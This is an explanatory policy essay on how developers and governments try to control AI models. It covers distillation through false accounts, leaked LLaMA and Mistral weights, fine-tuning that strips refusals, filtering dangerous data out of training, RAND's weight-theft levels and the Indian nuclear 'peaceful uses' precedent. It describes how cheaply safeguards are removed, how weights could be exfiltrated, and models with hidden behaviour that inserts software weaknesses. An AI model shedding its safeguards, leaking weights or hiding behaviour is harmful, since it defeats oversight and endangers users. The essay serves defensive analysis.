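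Developers can also make their answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, and Google has defences that can degrade the performance of a model trained on its answers. The agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This could work well, since a company might not notice the bad data until it had trained on it. But a wrongly suspected customer would unknowingly pay for worse answers. Toner warns more generally that strict measures would flag legitimate activity and could divert effort from preventing theft of the weights, which would be much more damaging.

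Sharing information also helps, because a company that one developer bans can move to another or reach the same model through a cloud provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. Other companies' observations helped Anthropic identify the February campaigns, but there is no public evidence that sharing has reduced copying.

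Governments could punish the companies instead of pursuing their accounts, but the US government has so far mostly avoided doing so. On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo condemning industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS, he singled out China and warned that copiers could strip out security measures. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was unimpressed by the promised response of sharing information, developing best practices and "exploring" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began the day before the memo and continued for months.

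According to a Reuters report that Uren cites, the Commerce Department was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist in mid-June. The administration held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. Uren thinks the order against Fable and Mythos probably would have stopped the copying, but only because it stopped everyone from using the models. He expects lesser restrictions to have little effect while reselling remains so profitable.

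Anthropic wants the government to penalise the companies copying its models, and points out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Sanctions might deter later campaigns, because a company that depends on American investors has more to lose from them than from another round of bans. Alibaba would still have whatever its Qwen models had already learned from Claude.

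## Fine-tuning and leaks: control after the weights are out

Alibaba did not have Claude's weights, so it used thousands of false accounts to copy some of Claude's abilities. Anyone who obtains a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, needs no account, and can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Meta lost control of its first LLaMA models when their weights leaked in March 2023, and it has since chosen to publish the weights of later models.

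### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta first offered LLaMA on February 24, 2023, under a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Researchers could apply to download the models, which had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. On March 3, someone uploaded the package to the forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. The upload was a torrent, which people download from one another's computers, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove.

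Meta could still act against websites. On March 20, 2023, it sent GitHub, a code-sharing site, a *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) about a repository that it said hosted the model or helped people download it. GitHub applied the complaint to that repository and its copies, 403 in all. By then the torrent had been circulating for 17 days.

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that it had apparently done little vetting and should have expected the model to spread (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered letting them use a copy on Meta's own servers. The senators also accepted that having the full model allows research that a hosted service does not.

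As with Project Glasswing, each extra person with access made a leak more likely. Anthropic can close a leaked account, but Meta had no way to recall the leaked weights.

Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak involving far fewer people. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2 so that a few customers could start work quickly. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning compressed by storing each number less precisely.

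Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. He could be relaxed about the leak because the model was already old and Mistral gave away other models. A watermark can help a developer identify whose copy leaked, which may make the next customer more careful, but it doesn't stop people from using the copy.

### Llama's ban on military use

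Meta let anyone download its later Llama models, subject to conditions. For Llama 3, it prohibited uses including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Llama.

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that a team including researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, built a tool called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather intelligence and answer military questions, and hoped to use it later for planning and command decisions. Meta's director of public policy replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

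It is unclear which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also mentions Llama 2 but cites the February 2023 research paper. If the researchers used the first LLaMA, they could have downloaded it from the torrent without agreeing to any licence.

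ChatBIT may not have been very useful. Its makers trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, which a Meta research executive called "a drop in the ocean", and Reuters found no evidence that the army had put it into service. Cheung describes other Chinese research on Llama, including a simulation by the aviation company AVIC in which a Llama 2 system improved scores for jamming enemy radar by about 25 to 31 percent, and concludes that such work is improving China's defence capabilities. The papers are good evidence that military researchers ignored Meta's terms, but simulations and the researchers' own demonstrations are much weaker evidence that the army gained anything.

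The following Monday, Meta announced that US defence and security agencies could use Llama, which the Deccan Herald described as an exception to the acceptable use policy. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* suggested that the news about China could have been the reason. The news may have affected the timing, but Meta had probably planned the change earlier, since it could hardly have arranged the partnerships and projects involved over a weekend. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies and described work already under way, including a Scale AI project to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

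Meta also made exceptions for Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). Meta said it would consider adding more countries "in consultation with the US government".

Kaplan promoted Llama to these governments by pointing out how little control Meta would have. The governments could download it, fine-tune it on secret data, run it on classified networks and install it on devices in the field. OpenAI later refused to let the Pentagon install its models on such devices. A government with its own copy of Llama doesn't need to negotiate with the developer over refusals or threaten it, because the government's engineers can train the refusals away.

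### What a licence can do once copies exist

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets Meta end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms. The user must then stop using the model and delete it, and California courts settle any dispute. But the licence gives Meta no right to inspect a user's computers. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model answers. Reuters learned of ChatBIT because its makers published a paper about it. Even if Meta had sued them and won, a California judgment would probably have had little effect on the Chinese army.

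A licence has more influence over companies with lawyers and assets. Meta requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and such a company is easy to find and worth suing. The FAQ gives the example of an electricity company in Burlington, which may not use Llama to manage the city's grid. Another answer covers whether an EU resident working for a non-EU company may use the versions of Llama that handle images, which Meta does not license to EU-based companies. Questions this detailed suggest that some businesses read the terms closely and try to follow them.

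The ban on military use therefore had the least effect on the military that Meta most wanted to exclude. It may have deterred a law-abiding defence company in a country without an exception. American contractors presumably wanted Meta's permission before selling products built on Llama, and Meta gave it.

Cloud companies can add some enforcement. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others run Llama for customers and may apply their own terms. A user who breaks the rules can lose access to the service, as Unit 8200 did on Azure. But the user can download the same model and run it elsewhere, and the smaller Llama models run on an ordinary computer.

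### Why fine-tuning can undo refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer then trains it to answer helpfully and to refuse certain requests. This later training mostly changes when the model uses that knowledge. Suppose the pretraining text included a lot about a dangerous virus, and the developer trains the model to refuse questions about the virus 99% of the time. The knowledge is still in the weights, so more training can make the refusals rare again without teaching the model any virology.

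*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around a model's underlying abilities. By 2023, researchers had found that a little further training was enough to undo refusals, even when the training examples were harmless. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer letters can therefore weaken the model's safeguards by accident.

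A developer that runs fine-tuning on its own servers has several ways to keep the process from removing a model's restrictions. It can search the customer's training examples for dangerous material. It can also test the finished model before the customer uses it, which matters because even harmless examples can weaken the restrictions. Because the customer never receives the altered weights, the developer can keep its filters on the new model or delete the model. These checks can miss things, but the developer gets another chance to catch a problem each time someone uses the model.

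When a user retrains a downloaded copy, nobody else sees the training data or the result, so the user can continue until the refusals are gone. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids deliberately removing safety measures, but Meta is no better able to detect this than it is to detect military use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, says a user can strip the safeguards from the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest downloadable model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

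### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One approach, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when it encounters dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo existing methods. (At each step, the training software adjusts the weights after processing a small batch of text.) They therefore tried to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place.

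The researchers used a language model to pick out important terms from about 24,000 biology documents related to possible biological threats. Software then searched all the training text for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need further checking. In the full version of the system, a small classifier determined which of the remaining documents to remove, because a school textbook and a paper on making viruses more infectious may share vocabulary. This checking added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training text.

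O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models on a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original set just by picking the longest answer, so they cleaned the questions first. On a harder version, in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

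The researchers next tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than in any comparable earlier study they found. The filtered models still had little knowledge of the subject. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best of the other safeguards.

| Test | Filtered training text | Circuit breaking |
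|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Long fine-tuning on the removed subject | Largely holds | Fails |
| Giving the model a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and giving it the passage | Fails | Fails |

The two defences cover different weaknesses, so a developer could use both, but no combination passed the last test. That failure is less alarming than it looks because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, somebody who can already find the right passage may not need a model to read it to them. A model could still help by explaining the passage to a beginner or combining it with many others.

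This is the most promising result for developers who want to publish weights, though the attack the models withstood was cheap. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. An attacker with $10,000 could spend more than 70 times as much. The models were also small and much less capable than the best of their time, and a larger model may infer more of the missing biology from what remains.

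Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. A model can be a good programmer without having read about dangerous pathogens. But hacking skill like Mythos Preview's comes with general coding ability, and removing every text that teaches coding would ruin the model for ordinary work. So filtering might make published weights safer in biology while doing little to prevent hacking.

Filtering also can't help with models whose developers don't use it. In September 2026, an American developer said that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The House committee, which cites this finding, notes that Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. By that measure, Project Glasswing gave defenders five months before a similar ability became available to anyone with enough computing power.

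### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't make its safeguards permanent can estimate how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its first language model with downloadable weights since GPT-2 in 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might.

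The retrained model did worse in both areas than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It was slightly better than other downloadable models at some biology tasks but did not greatly extend what was already possible. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to publish the weights.

This test is much more useful than checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because its conclusion doesn't depend on safeguards that a user can remove. But the result applies only to the methods OpenAI tried in 2025. Attackers keep getting better tools and training data, including answers from newer models, and the developer can't withdraw the weights if a later test gives a worse result.

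Comparing new models with those already available to download also allows capabilities to rise a long way in small steps. If every developer may publish a model 5% more capable than the best one available, ten releases in a row raise the level by 1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%. Zhipu's model has raised the baseline, so an American developer could now publish a dangerous hacking model and truthfully say that it added little to what people could already download. That argument makes sense for one developer, since withholding its model would not remove Zhipu's, but it lets the least cautious developer set the standard for the rest.

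### Keeping the weights from thieves

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose them to a thief. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
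| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The attackers RAND considered ranged from one person with a few days and about $1,000 to perhaps a thousand experts with several years and up to $1 billion. RAND listed 38 ways to attack, including hacking and bribing or threatening employees. It advised developers to keep the weights on fewer machines, let fewer people access them, and prepare for dishonest insiders. Resisting a determined state would take much more, such as completely isolated networks, and RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies.

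Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights is especially useful. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. At one megabyte a second, the copy would take more than 11 days, which gives the developer's staff time to notice it. The limit needn't hurt customers much, because the text a model writes is tiny compared with its weights. A thief could compress the weights first, and at a quarter of the size, like some quantised copies, they would take about three days.

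Commercial success makes the weights harder to secure. Anthropic sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov on its own systems, so copies of the weights can't all be kept in one company's building. Keeping the weights on a completely isolated network is also difficult when the model has to answer millions of people over the internet.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted its ASL-3 security standard, which aimed to stop sophisticated criminals. The company said the standard did not cover states that targeted it with new methods. That target is closer to RAND's third level than its fourth. The restriction on Chinese customers could therefore keep out a company that obeys the rules, or even one that buys false accounts, and still fail against Chinese intelligence.

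Insiders have stolen valuable secrets from AI companies. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with copying confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. He took designs rather than weights, but the LLaMA and Mistral leaks did release weights. Neither leak seems to have required hacking, since LLaMA's probably began with a researcher Meta had approved and Mistral's came from an employee of a trusted customer. A theft of weights by a spy agency would be much harder to notice, because copying leaves the original in place and the agency would gain nothing by publishing the model.

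### American companies and Chinese downloadable models

Although American developers try to keep their models from China, American companies are downloading Chinese ones. The House committee's report, published on November 20, 2026, found that start-ups and very large companies use them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American models. Alibaba's Qwen is especially popular with developers. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face in March.

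Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs these models on American servers and has never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and later disclosed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi, as Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported. Until then, users had no easy way to know that they were using a Chinese model.

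The committee compares this to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. It argues that models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that other companies buy. Replacing a model could take months after someone finds it.

The comparison with telephone equipment is weaker on control. A telephone company needs spare parts and software updates from its equipment's maker, whereas Alibaba can't see or switch off Airbnb's copies of Qwen. The committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered keeping its most advanced models in China. If it did, Airbnb wouldn't get the next Qwen, but it could keep using the old one while it looked for a replacement. An American company that rents access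 to Claude could lose it in an afternoon, as Fable's customers did in June.

A Chinese developer does keep some influence through how it trained the model. The committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Fine-tuning would not reliably remove such behaviour, for much the same reason that training a model to refuse does not remove its knowledge. A programming model could do great harm by putting a subtle weakness into its users' software, so it makes sense to check models like Composer 2 more strictly than customer-support assistants, which have few chances to do serious harm.

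Criminals can download the same models as Airbnb. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The committee cites public reports that the hackers used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If they ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek had no account to close, and no order to the company from the American or Chinese government could have stopped the attack.

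The committee's 12 recommendations concentrate on users it can identify. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials". This would list the models inside a product, so Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi. A contractor that depends on government income has good reason to comply. The rules would do little about a foreign hacker, but they could limit how much American infrastructure comes to rely on Chinese models.

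The committee also wants a strong American alternative, which Meta has started to offer. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta released a downloadable model called Muse Glimmer in August, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for American open models to be the best in the world. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and planned to publish the weights of another model, Muse Spark 1.2. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, so the Chinese army could use Muse Glimmer without breaking the licence.

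## The "peaceful uses" promise and India's 1974 nuclear test

Meta's licence banned military use of Llama, but Meta had no way to check what people did with the copies they downloaded. Canada and the United States had taken a similar risk in the 1950s, when they supplied India with a nuclear reactor and the heavy water to run it. They relied on India's promise to use both only for peaceful purposes, known as an end-use assurance, and kept almost no means of checking. On May 18, 1974, India set off a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from the reactor and called the explosion peaceful.

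### A reactor supplied on a promise

On April 28, 1956, Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as foreign aid. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, Canada would pay for the design and equipment and train the staff, while India would provide the site, labour and local materials. India would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The two governments put off deciding who would supply the fuel.

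The United States sold India the heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, approved the sale of 21 tons at $28 a pound, about $1.2 million in all, according to its minutes. The commissioners determined that supplying the last 11 tons was "in the interest of the national security". The reactor's name, CIRUS, combined the initials of Canada, India and the United States.

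CIRUS could make bomb material without modification. Some of the uranium in a reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the spent fuel, a process called *reprocessing*. If the operator removes the fuel early, the plutonium is especially suitable for weapons. But plutonium can also fuel power stations, so a reprocessing plant did not prove that India wanted a bomb.

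Canada tried to add some checks when it supplied fuel in 1960. The State Department's *Safeguards* (1960), a secret record of talks with a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, describes the terms Canada obtained. India would inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together, and it would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel. CIRUS would also burn Indian fuel, and both sides recognised that nobody could tell which country's fuel the plutonium came from. The American official told Williamson that he thought "the Canadians had no safeguards".

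According to Williamson, the head of Canada's atomic energy company negotiated the terms with Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, and Canada's foreign ministry learned of them only afterwards. By then the reactor was almost ready. The Canadians feared that if they held out, India would finish it alone with Indian fuel, and that a failure would damage Canada's prestige. Canada could have demanded inspections much more effectively in 1956, when India still needed the reactor.

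### What counted as peaceful

The American heavy-water contract limited use of the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", as quoted in a State Department cable (1970). The contract did not define "peaceful". The phrase "all lawful uses" in the Pentagon's AI contracts has a similar weakness, since the user is the first to judge what it covers.

India's interpretation was less absurd than it may seem now. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers were studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and harbours or release natural gas, and the US government had a programme of such tests. India could ask why an explosion to dig a harbour would count as peaceful if the United States set it off but not if India did.

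In the 1970 cable, the State Department answered that the technology was "indistinguishable from that of nuclear weapons", because any nuclear explosive can destroy things. The technical point is correct, but the department took its position from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which forbids all nuclear explosives to countries that did not already have them, and India had refused to sign it. India had an arguable case on the wording alone, but a much weaker one about what its suppliers had meant, which they had told India before the test.

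India's later conduct is the best evidence against its interpretation of "peaceful purposes", because no reading of that phrase covers making plutonium for weapons. Dawn reports that CIRUS went on to produce much of the plutonium in India's weapons stockpile.

### What the suppliers knew beforehand

The suppliers had years of warning. In 1968, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, Canadian experts told US diplomats that India had irradiated some reactor fuel lightly enough to yield weapons-grade plutonium. They said India could make up to 12 kilograms of it a year (the Nagasaki bomb contained about six).

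In *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970), State Department officials wrote that the United States would face a "very awkward situation" if India made explosives with American help and then pointed out that nobody had objected. In November 1970, they sent India a formal note stating their position. Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, gave a similar warning about Canadian plutonium after India stopped reporting its plutonium production figures.

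Neither warning dissuaded India. In 1972, the State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156* predicted that India would "undoubtedly label" any test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The study proposed ways to discourage a test, but it languished on the desk of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The US embassy in New Delhi had already reported that it saw no way for anyone to influence India's nuclear policy.

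American intelligence still failed to predict the date of the test, largely because Nixon and Kissinger gave nuclear proliferation a low priority. Better intelligence might not have helped much, because India already had the CIRUS reactor and the heavy water and could make its own fuel. The suppliers could threaten India's other projects but could not stop the reactor.

On the day of the test, Schneider, the US embassy's deputy chief, reviewed the exchange in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974). He wrote that the Indians "of course, do not agree with our interpretation". He also found "no dissimulation" by Indian officials about their plans, as they had said they were studying peaceful explosions. An assurance can therefore fail even when the buyer is fairly open about how it interprets the wording.

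### Canada cuts off supplies and Washington hesitates

Trudeau called the test a "betrayal", Firstpost reports, and Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment. The National Security Archive, drawing on Hungarian diplomatic papers, says the Soviet Union filled the gap. Moscow had tried to discourage the test but did not criticise India afterwards. *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* (Sarkar, 2013) found that the French atomic energy agency congratulated its Indian counterpart by telegram, while the French foreign ministry began renegotiating its contracts to impose stricter terms.

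The United States did much less than Canada. The day after the test, Kissinger (1974), by then also secretary of state, cabled that it would be "highly unwise to organize a worldwide reaction". He argued that protests would have little effect on other countries and would antagonise India without benefit, because the test must have come from a long-term programme. In October he visited New Delhi and described his talks with Prime Minister Indira Gandhi as "frank but very warm" in a report forwarded by Scowcroft (1974).

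Some officials disagreed. One wrote in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) that there was a "compelling political need" to challenge India over the heavy water, because other countries that might want a bomb were watching. But he wanted to wait until India had given assurances about Tarapur, a power station that used American fuel. American officials were reluctant to enforce the earlier promise while they were negotiating these assurances.

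American officials were also embarrassed by their own part in the test. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, recalls that when he was a Senate aide, a commission official told him by phone that the test was "a Canadian problem, not ours". In 1976 the State Department told the Senate that the American heavy water had leaked away at 10% a year and was gone after ten years. But losing 10% of what remains each year would leave about 35% after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Canada put the loss at under 1% a year, which would leave more than 90% over the same period.

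Leventhal calls this a cover-up, but according to the commission's 1974 paper, the American supply was "widely known" and Canada had mentioned it publicly several times. The State Department's explanation to the Senate was still wrong, and Leventhal says the resulting anger in Congress led to a much stricter law.

### Inspections and consent rights

India took the plutonium for its test from CIRUS, a reactor that no outsiders inspected. It could also have used the American reactors at Tarapur, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected, or a Canadian-designed power station in Rajasthan, which had been under an inspection agreement among Canada, India and the IAEA since 1971. The inspections may have deterred India from using those stations, although CIRUS was so convenient that it had little reason to try.

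This choice exposed a weakness in inspecting only the equipment a country imports. Suppose a country has two reactors, one imported and inspected and the other built at home. It can generate electricity with imported fuel, save its own uranium for the second reactor, and use that reactor to make bombs without breaking any promise. *Full-scope safeguards* close this gap by requiring the buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear sites, including those it built itself, before a supplier will sell it anything.

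The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made full-scope safeguards a condition for exporting reactors and fuel to countries without recognised nuclear weapons. It also strengthened consent rights, under which a buyer needs American permission to reprocess spent fuel or transfer it to another country. Consent over reprocessing is valuable because reprocessing is the last step before the plutonium is ready for a bomb. According to Leventhal, India's reprocessing plant came from a consortium of American and European companies, although US and Indian documents had described it as Indian-made.

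A supplier that imposed strict terms alone would only have lost customers, so after the test the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. The group did not require full-scope safeguards until 1992. Sarkar found that even India's ambassador in Paris advised his government to accept tough French terms, because lax terms for India would mean lax terms for the reprocessing plant France was selling to Pakistan.

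The new policy worked better on countries that still needed to buy nuclear technology. Canada and the United States used access to that technology to press Italy, Japan and South Korea, which had already signed the NPT, to ratify it. All three had done so by mid-1976. Canada also learned to define its terms, and its 2010 agreement with India limits the supplied items to peaceful, non-explosive uses (Government of India, 2023).

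### Tarapur and the power to stop fuel

Tarapur was a much better test than CIRUS of a supplier's power to withhold something the buyer needs. Its two American reactors ran on enriched uranium, and India could not make enough of it. In a 1963 agreement, the United States had promised to supply the fuel for 30 years. Sarkar found that India had turned down French reactors offered without inspections and chosen the American ones because they came with a favourable loan, so a supplier could offer good terms and get inspections in return.

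American officials expected to gain influence as well as sales. Sarkar (2018) quotes an argument circulating in the State Department that being a leading supplier of reactors would let the United States "exercise the maximum control". OpenAI used a similar argument to defend its agreement with the Pentagon.

The 1978 Act tested this control, because Congress applied the new conditions to the existing agreement. India refused to open all its nuclear sites and said the United States was breaking its contract. The regulator recommended against further exports in 1980, but President Jimmy Carter overrode the restriction and approved a shipment, little more than two years after signing the Act. The Senate held hearings that June, published as *The Tarapur Nuclear Fuel Export Issue* (1980), and eventually voted narrowly to let the shipment go ahead.

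In July 1982 the US government still could not keep supplying India with fuel under its own law, so it proposed that France do so instead. India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of parliament, that the 1963 agreement and the inspections would otherwise remain intact. France did not demand inspection of India's other sites, so India kept both its fuel supply and the option of building nuclear weapons.

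As the 1963 agreement neared its end in 1993, France repeated the earlier American demand. It would stop deliveries unless India signed the NPT, which would have opened all of India's facilities to inspection (India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*). India refused again. China sold India fuel in the mid-1990s, and Russia did so in the early 2000s. In 2006 Russia agreed to supply more, despite American reservations, under an exception for fuel needed to operate a reactor safely (Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006)).

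None of these refusals closed Tarapur for long. Amritt's *Nuclear treaty benefits start to flow* reports that by 2010 its two old reactors were running at 90% and 99% of capacity. The refusals also did not persuade India to open its weapons sites, because the power station, though valuable, was worth much less to India than its nuclear programme as a whole.

But dependence on imported fuel did protect the original, narrower restriction. In the early 1980s India claimed that it could use Tarapur's plutonium for anything, including weapons, once the agreement expired in 1993. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) disputed this and argued that the United States could suspend French fuel deliveries until India dropped the claim. India ultimately kept the station under inspection. Business India (1993) quoted the head of India's atomic energy commission as saying that plutonium from Tarapur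 went back into Tarapur under IAEA safeguards. Russia's fuel also came with inspections, as India told its critics, according to Nuclear Engineering International. All the replacement suppliers wanted Tarapur inspected, but only some cared about the rest of India's nuclear programme.

### The 2008 exemption

India tested more nuclear weapons in 1998 and still had not signed the NPT when President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced on July 18, 2005, that the United States would resume nuclear cooperation with India. *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Huntley 2005) notes that Britain and France soon followed, while Canada sought closer ties but kept its restrictions for the time being.

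The main reason was strategic. Bush wanted India as a partner against China, according to The India Forum (2019). A speaker for the Carnegie Endowment (2006) reported that one architect of the deal thought India's problem was that "it does not have enough nuclear weapons". The speaker opposed the deal and was quoting an unnamed official second-hand, but the remark fits the administration's policy.

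Congress had to change American law, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to exempt India from full-scope safeguards. The group decides by consensus, so each of its 45 member governments held a veto. If each had independently had a 5% chance of refusing, the exemption would have had about a 10% chance of passing (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10). Several smaller members objected, but the United States lobbied hard, none of them wanted to be the country that blocked the exemption, and it passed in September 2008. The vetoes provided little protection once the most powerful member wanted the exemption and could press the others one at a time.

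The deal's supporters had a reasonable case. India would not give up its weapons, and 30 years of refusing to trade had not changed that. In exchange for the exemption, India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear sites and open the civilian ones to inspectors, including reactors that nobody had inspected before. But India chose which reactors to call civilian, and importing uranium for those could let it use more of its own for bombs. Full-scope safeguards had been meant to fix this weakness.

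Leventhal wanted India to honour its original promise first, by putting CIRUS and its plutonium, or an equal amount from another reactor, under inspection. According to the National Security Archive, India instead agreed to close CIRUS, which ran until 2010. Canada signed its new nuclear agreement with India in June 2010. The Express Tribune's *Canada, India sign landmark nuclear deal* quotes Singh as saying there was "absolutely no scope whatsoever" for India to misuse what it received.

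### What carries over to AI models

Writers on AI disagree about whether nuclear controls are a useful model. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that both technologies need finite physical inputs, such as enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and large amounts of computing power for a leading AI model. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, arguing that the two technologies are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely and that companies profit from spreading their models widely.

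The critics are right about model weights, because copying them leaves the original file unchanged and even perfect counting would find nothing missing. Stealing plutonium reduces the amount left, and inspectors can look for the loss by measuring how much enters a plant and how much leaves. But at a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms a year, a 1% measurement error could hide 10 kilograms, more than the eight that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, so inspectors also use cameras and seals.

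FissionStack's *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* accepts this and proposes accounting for identifiable AI systems in use rather than for weights. That could work for a hospital or a power company that wants to comply. A military that wanted to hide a system would leave it out of the accounts, as India could have done with plutonium when it inspected itself.

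Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, because somebody has to manufacture each one and the largest data centres are hard to hide. AI Frontiers doubts that chips will remain a bottleneck if progress comes to depend less on computing power. Even if they do, an inspector in a data centre full of registered chips would need access to the software to learn whether a copy of Qwen was answering questions from Airbnb guests or planning a bombing raid.

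Consent rights work well for models that the developer hosts but poorly for models that people download. Fine-tuning resembles reprocessing nuclear fuel because both can turn something the supplier permitted into something the supplier forbade.

| Nuclear control | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
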